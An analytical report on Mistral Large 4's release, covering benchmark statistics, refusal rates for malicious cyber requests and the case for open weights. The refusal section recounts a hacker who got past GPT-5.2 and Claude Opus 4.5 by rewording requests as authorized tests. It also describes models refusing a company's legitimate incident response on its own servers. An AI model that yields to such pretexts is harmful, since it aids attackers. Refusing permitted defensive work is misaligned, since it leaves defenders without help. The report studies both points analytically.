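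The lead over Kimi K3 is less than three points and could also be due to chance. The gap of nearly ten points to GLM-5.3 is probably real, and the gap to DeepSeek-V4-Pro certainly is.

### Requests that do not sound malicious

Real attackers can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At the preview's 5%, the chance would be 64%. In practice, a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, so the attempts are not independent, but an attacker can also change the wording.

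Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, examined the case of a hacker who did this with closed models by presenting his requests as part of an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. After each flag, he toned down the request and stressed that he had permission, which worked every time. A high refusal rate on requests that openly describe a crime would not have predicted that outcome.

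Mistral says that Large 4's built-in guardrails distinguish defensive tasks from malicious ones. On the tasks Mistral chose, the model refuses nearly all of the malicious prompts and solves most of CyberGym-E2E. These two groups are easy to tell apart, because the malicious prompts are requests for malware and the CyberGym-E2E tasks involve repairing an open-source project. It is harder to judge a request that a defender and an attacker would word the same way, such as a request to prove that a flaw in a certain program is real. The Lawfare analysis concludes that nobody can separate legitimate work from criminal hacking without more context, and a model normally has only what the user tells it.

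The refusal rate on harmful requests should also be reported alongside the rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as its harmful ones to measure this. Mistral could run Large 4 on the ten harmless requests about hacking and publish both rates. That would test its claim about unnecessary refusals more directly than the Cyber Index does, though ten short prompts is a small sample.

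### Whether to publish a model with these skills

CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency response team, describes language models as dual-use because defenders use them to improve security and attackers use them for attacks. Disagreement over releasing such a model is mostly about which group gains more from having the weights, and what happens if attackers gain more.

Defenders have a strong complaint about refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that restrictions on cloud models can block malware analysis and delay the response to an attack, while attackers often run models without them. Talos is the security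 research group of Cisco, which Cornelißen lists as an early adopter of Large 4, so it isn't neutral. The Hugging Face incident is still good evidence, because the team needed help urgently and had every right to investigate its own servers.

The other complaint is that a provider can withdraw a closed model. Nolan also reports that in June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Mistral argues that losing a capability during an incident can become a critical security risk. A security team that has the weights on its own machines avoids this risk but has to keep those machines running.

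The main argument against open release is that it is permanent. If someone finds a dangerous new use for a closed model, the provider can tighten its filters, close accounts or take the model offline. Mistral can do all this for its own API but not for copies that people have already downloaded. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that people can also weaken a downloaded model's safeguards by modifying it, which sometimes makes it perform worse.

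How much this matters depends on "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. Two open models outscore Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and attackers can download those too, so the added danger from releasing Large 4 may be modest. The benefit to defenders is also smaller, since they can download those models as well. The release then mainly helps organisations that want a European supplier or can't use Chinese models. These are more likely to be banks and government agencies than criminals, who have little reason to care where a model comes from.

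However, the index is an imperfect guide to uplift because it covers only defensive work. Large 4 might help an attacker more than its overall rank suggests, since the preview had the top score on CyberGym-E2E, which includes reproducing flaws. A proper estimate would compare how well people of similar skill attack a test system using Large 4, other open models or no model.

Closed providers could address the complaint about refusals without publishing weights by checking who their customers are and relaxing restrictions for real security teams, much as Mistral did for its partners in October. These checks give the provider context that the model lacks. They don't stop a provider from withdrawing access, but Mistral could have addressed that by licensing the weights privately to vetted organisations, which could then run the model for as long as they liked.

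Private licensing has its own drawbacks. Files can leak, and someone has to decide who counts as a defender. It also works best for large organisations that arrange access before they need it. Weights that anyone can download without permission are more useful to a small company, or to a team like Hugging Face's that discovers during an attack that its usual model won't help.

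## Comparison with DeepSeek, Z.ai and other models

With the final release, Mistral claimed to have the best open-weight model for coding and one of the most capable open models overall. *Le modèle français Mistral Large 4 passe en open source* (Boero, 2026) reported the coding claim as first place in the world among open models. The main rivals are two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Nolan, GLM-5.3 had a reputation as the best open model in the world.

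Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.3 on coding, and level with or somewhat ahead of DeepSeek's model. It trails DeepSeek's model on cybersecurity and both models on general ability.

| Measure | Large 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 19.3% | 17.8% | Too close to rank |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 31% | 40% | Level with GLM-5.3, probably ahead of DeepSeek |
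| Coding Agent Index | 48% | No figure given | About 49% | Level with GLM-5.3 |
| Cyber Index | 51% | 57% | 36% | Behind DeepSeek, ahead of GLM-5.3 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | 32 | 32 | Behind both |

### Grading on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition launched the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark on 27 October, two days before Mistral's release. It has 132 private tasks, which Cognition built with the maintainers of open-source projects. In each task, a model has to change a real project, and the score reflects whether a maintainer would accept the change. A maintainer may reject a working fix because it rewrites far more than it needs to, ignores the project's style or is likely to break something else later.

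In the version of the evaluation that Artificial Analysis runs, software scores each change against a list of criteria that sets out the maintainers' standards. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and a language model, GPT-6 Luna, judges the rest. An attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion or if the model looked up the solution. Artificial Analysis explains that every other attempt gets partial credit according to the weights of the criteria it meets. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) differs from this account in describing the maintainers as scoring the changes themselves.

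A model could score about 19.7% by earning either full credit on 26 of the 132 tasks or 70% on 37 of them, with zero on the rest. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would accept a fifth of the model's changes.

Large 4's lead over DeepSeek is 0.4 points, or about half of one task. Its lead over GLM-5.3 is 1.9 points, about two and a half tasks. Mistral doesn't give the number of attempts per task. If it was three, as in Artificial Analysis' procedure, the standard error of the difference between Large 4 and DeepSeek would be at most

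$$\sqrt{\frac{0.197\times0.803+0.193\times0.807}{396}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, treating the attempts as independent. Partial credit would make it somewhat smaller, and a single attempt per task would make it larger. Either way, chance could easily account for both leads, and also for the 2.4 points that separate Large 4 from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Mistral's statement that Large 4 took the lead on FrontierCode is true of its chart, but four models with scores between 17.3% and 19.7% are effectively tied.

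Another result is stronger evidence against the claim. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, it gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% on the same 132 tasks, the highest score of any open model it had tested. That is almost nine points higher than DeepSeek's score in Mistral's chart, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis tested a version called "1017", probably for 17 October, at maximum reasoning effort. Mistral's FrontierCode chart says only "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash", so it may show an older and weaker version. The harness could also explain the difference, since Artificial Analysis used its own, Stirrup. In that case Large 4 might also score well above 19.7% in Stirrup, and its 19.7% would not be comparable with DeepSeek's 28%. But if the main reason is the newer version of DeepSeek's model, Large 4 was already well behind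 that version on the day Mistral announced that Large 4 was ahead.

### Terminal-Bench and the Coding Agent Index

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, Large 4 passed between one and three more attempts out of 198 than GLM-5.3. The standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so a one-point lead is no evidence that either model is better. The ten-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real for these 66 tasks. It is less certain that Large 4 would also win on other terminal tasks.

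The Coding Agent Index averages Terminal-Bench with two other coding tests. Nolan reported in Fortune that, according to Mistral, Large 4 narrowly beats all other open models on the index and ties with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench. Mistral's own post instead calls GLM-5.3 the leading open model on the index, with Large 4 "effectively tied", and claims the lead on Terminal-Bench for Large 4.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two results. This would be an easy mistake because the title of Mistral's Terminal-Bench chart starts with "Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index". Mistral could also have given Fortune slightly different numbers before publication. The post is the better source, and a company is unlikely to understate its own ranking.

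GLM-5.3 leads on the index by about one point. With three attempts at each task, the standard error of the difference between two models scoring near 48% is about 2.5 points, so "effectively tied" is a fair description.

Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which is the stronger part of this comparison. Mistral's chart runs to 20 million tokens per task, so the count must include text that the model processes again at every step, and much of the saving probably comes from shorter sessions. The comparison is a little rough because each company divides text into tokens differently. The same file may be 10,000 tokens for one model and 11,000 for another, but such differences are much too small to explain 47%. For a developer choosing between the two models, equal results with about half the tokens matter more than a point on the index in either direction.

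### Two human evaluations by Surge

Automatic tests can miss things that programmers care about, such as whether code is easy to read. Mistral therefore also had human raters from Surge AI compare the model's code with that of its rivals, once for the preview and once for the final release. The raters weren't told which model had written which code.

For the preview, professional annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. Mistral gave these averages:

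| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

For the final release, graders saw two answers to the same prompt side by side and chose the better one:

| Opponent | Prompts on which graders preferred Large 4 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% |

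These results don't establish that Mistral Large 4 improved against GLM-5.3 between the preview, which had a narrow lead in average ratings, and the final release, which won almost two prompts in three. Converting the preview's lead into a win rate requires knowing how much the ratings vary. Suppose the difference between the two models' ratings follows a bell curve around the preview's average lead of 0.14 points. If the standard deviation from prompt to prompt is 1.4 points, the preview would have beaten GLM-5.3 on about 54% of prompts. If it is 0.5 points, the preview would have won about 61%, close to the final release's result. Mistral published neither the spread of the ratings nor the prompts, and the preview did not take part in the second evaluation.

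The changes in the opponents don't help either. Anthropic's model changed from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, GLM-5.2 dropped out and DeepSeek came in.

The second evaluation is more useful for comparing Large 4 with its rivals at the time of release, though Mistral doesn't give the number of prompts. The 64% win rate over GLM-5.3 is clearly different from an even split if there were at least about 50 independent prompts, so that preference is probably real. The 56% win rate over DeepSeek would need about 270 prompts, so it could be due to chance if the sample was smaller. Mistral commissioned both evaluations and chose the opponents, which is a reason for some caution, as Maier also notes. Still, these results are the best evidence that people may like Large 4's code more than its near-ties on automatic tests suggest.

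### Cybersecurity

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index, which covers finding and repairing flaws in source code, doesn't support his claim about cyber. Large 4 scores 51%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scores 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, scores 56%.

Large 4 beats GLM-5.3 by 15 points, but it beats GLM-5.3 Flash, another Z.ai model in the same chart, by only one point, with Flash scoring 50%. Companies usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, faster model, and this one scores 14.2% on FrontierCode, below GLM-5.3's 17.8%. A weaker coding model is unlikely to be so much better at finding and patching flaws. GLM-5.3 probably refuses more of the tasks, and each refusal counts as a failure. Part of Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 may therefore come from refusing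 fewer tasks rather than from greater skill. A security team considering Z.ai would presumably choose Flash and find little difference from Large 4.

### The choice of rivals

Mistral compared Large 4 with different versions of its competitors' models from one measure to the next:

| Comparison | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, preview | V4 Pro 0813 | None named |
| Surge ratings, preview | None | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 |
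| FrontierCode 2.0, final release | V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Coding Agent Index, final release | V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, final release | V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3 |
| Surge paired choices, final release | V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
| Cyber Index, final release | V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Refusals of malicious requests, final release | V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 |

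Much of this has an innocent explanation. Artificial Analysis had tested the 1017 version by the end of October, so Mistral could use those scores in the charts based on Artificial Analysis' indexes. Human evaluations take time to organise, so Surge may have started its evaluation before 17 October. Mistral may also have left out the version number to save space, in which case the versions are the same.

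The effect still favours Mistral where the margins are smallest. Large 4 narrowly beats DeepSeek on two benchmarks, FrontierCode and Surge, and these are the only two comparisons in which the version is unclear. Three of the final release's capability charts name the 1017 version. They include one clear win for Large 4, on Terminal-Bench, and one loss, on the Cyber Index.

Xiaomi's model appears only in the Cyber Index chart. According to Downing, it was among the open models that scored higher than the preview on the Intelligence Index in early October. It would therefore have been a natural comparison in the coding charts too.

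### The Intelligence Index: 38, 25 and 26

The final release scores 26 on the Intelligence Index, and the preview scored 25 at the end of October. Downing had reported a score of 38 for the preview on 9 October. Anyone who compared only the 38 with the 26 would conclude that three weeks of training made the model much worse.

The preview's two scores, 38 and 25, come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, a September snapshot of its home page, shows that version 4.3 came out on 7 September. Version 5 followed on 27 October, so the 38 must come from version 4.3 or a minor update of it. Artificial Analysis' comparison of Mistral's models lists the 25 under version 5.0.1. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, gives the same explanation and adds that twelve open models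 lost 12 to 16 points when the version changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

Version 5 removed three tests, added FrontierCode 2.0 and a set of scientific tasks called Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised three others. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. 杨 concludes that the change removed points that models had gained from public questions, which can end up in training data. This is probably partly right, but it doesn't fit the pattern of scores very well. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps between open and closed models on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a set of 1,000 very difficult exam questions), both of which are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the announcement, scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for the leader, and 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68%. The new tests seem to be harder in ways that separate the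 best closed models from the rest, whether or not the questions are public.

The preview's position among open-weight models hardly changed between the old version and version 5. According to Le Fil IA, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 12 points to 26. If Claude Opus 5.5 also led the old version with 58, the best open-weight model scored 46 on it, eight points more than the preview. On version 5, the best open-weight model leads the preview by seven points, 32 to 25.

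The final release reduced that gap to six points. At their highest reasoning settings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 both score 32, and Large 4 scores 26. The gap is much too large to come from rounding. Coding may explain little of it. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so even if Large 4 scored only 19.7% in Artificial Analysis' run, against DeepSeek's 28%, it would lose 1.2 points of the index there. Three quarters of the index tests things other than coding, which were not the focus of the October training.

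Maier reports that Mistral's own model card describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones. He also found it ranked tenth of 23 models on 9 November, but those 23 can't have included every leading model, since Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 5 alone includes ten with scores above 26.

### Closed models

The best closed models are far ahead of Large 4 on every general measure and on coding. In Artificial Analysis' run of FrontierCode 2.0, which may not be strictly comparable with Mistral's chart, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and three other models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 42%. All four scores are more than twice Large 4's 19.7%. Differences between harnesses might move these scores by several points, but not by 20 or 30.

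The gap is smaller on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Nolan gives 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, compared with 41% for Large 4. Surge's human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts.

On FrontierCode, Large 4 is within reach of some closed models, though the leading ones are far ahead. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 25.2%, both below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017.

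Large 4's lower score on this index doesn't always come with a lower price. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55, more than twice as high as Large 4, and costs $1.27 per task, compared with $2.06 for Large 4. The main reason to choose Large 4 over closed models is therefore its open weights.

### Standing since the release

Mistral's charts left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably because its weights were not yet available. The omission was reasonable on 29 October, when Mistral published its own weights. Moonshot had already opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro but did not publish the weights until 4 November, which made the charts out of date six days after Mistral's release.

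| Measure | Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, simple harness | 25% (reported) | 67% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% (Mistral's chart) | 25.5% (Artificial Analysis' run) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench with the basic harness that Artificial Analysis uses for the Intelligence Index. Large 4 scored 25% with the same harness, which is a better comparison than its 41% in the Coding Agent Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 26 points ahead even of the 41%. Its lead on FrontierCode is less certain because the two scores may come from different setups. If Large 4 had been the best open model for coding before 4 November, it no longer was afterwards.

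Mistral also claimed to have the best open model built in the West. The evidence for this was stronger for coding than for general ability. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the preview tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open at 25, and the final release scored 26. On Terminal-Bench, Large 4 scored 41% and Muse Spark Open scored 6%.

Other models have also improved. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives a score of 47 to a closed model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in December. That is 21 points more than Large 4, but the model ranked only 41st among the 99 in its comparison group, which had a median score of 43.
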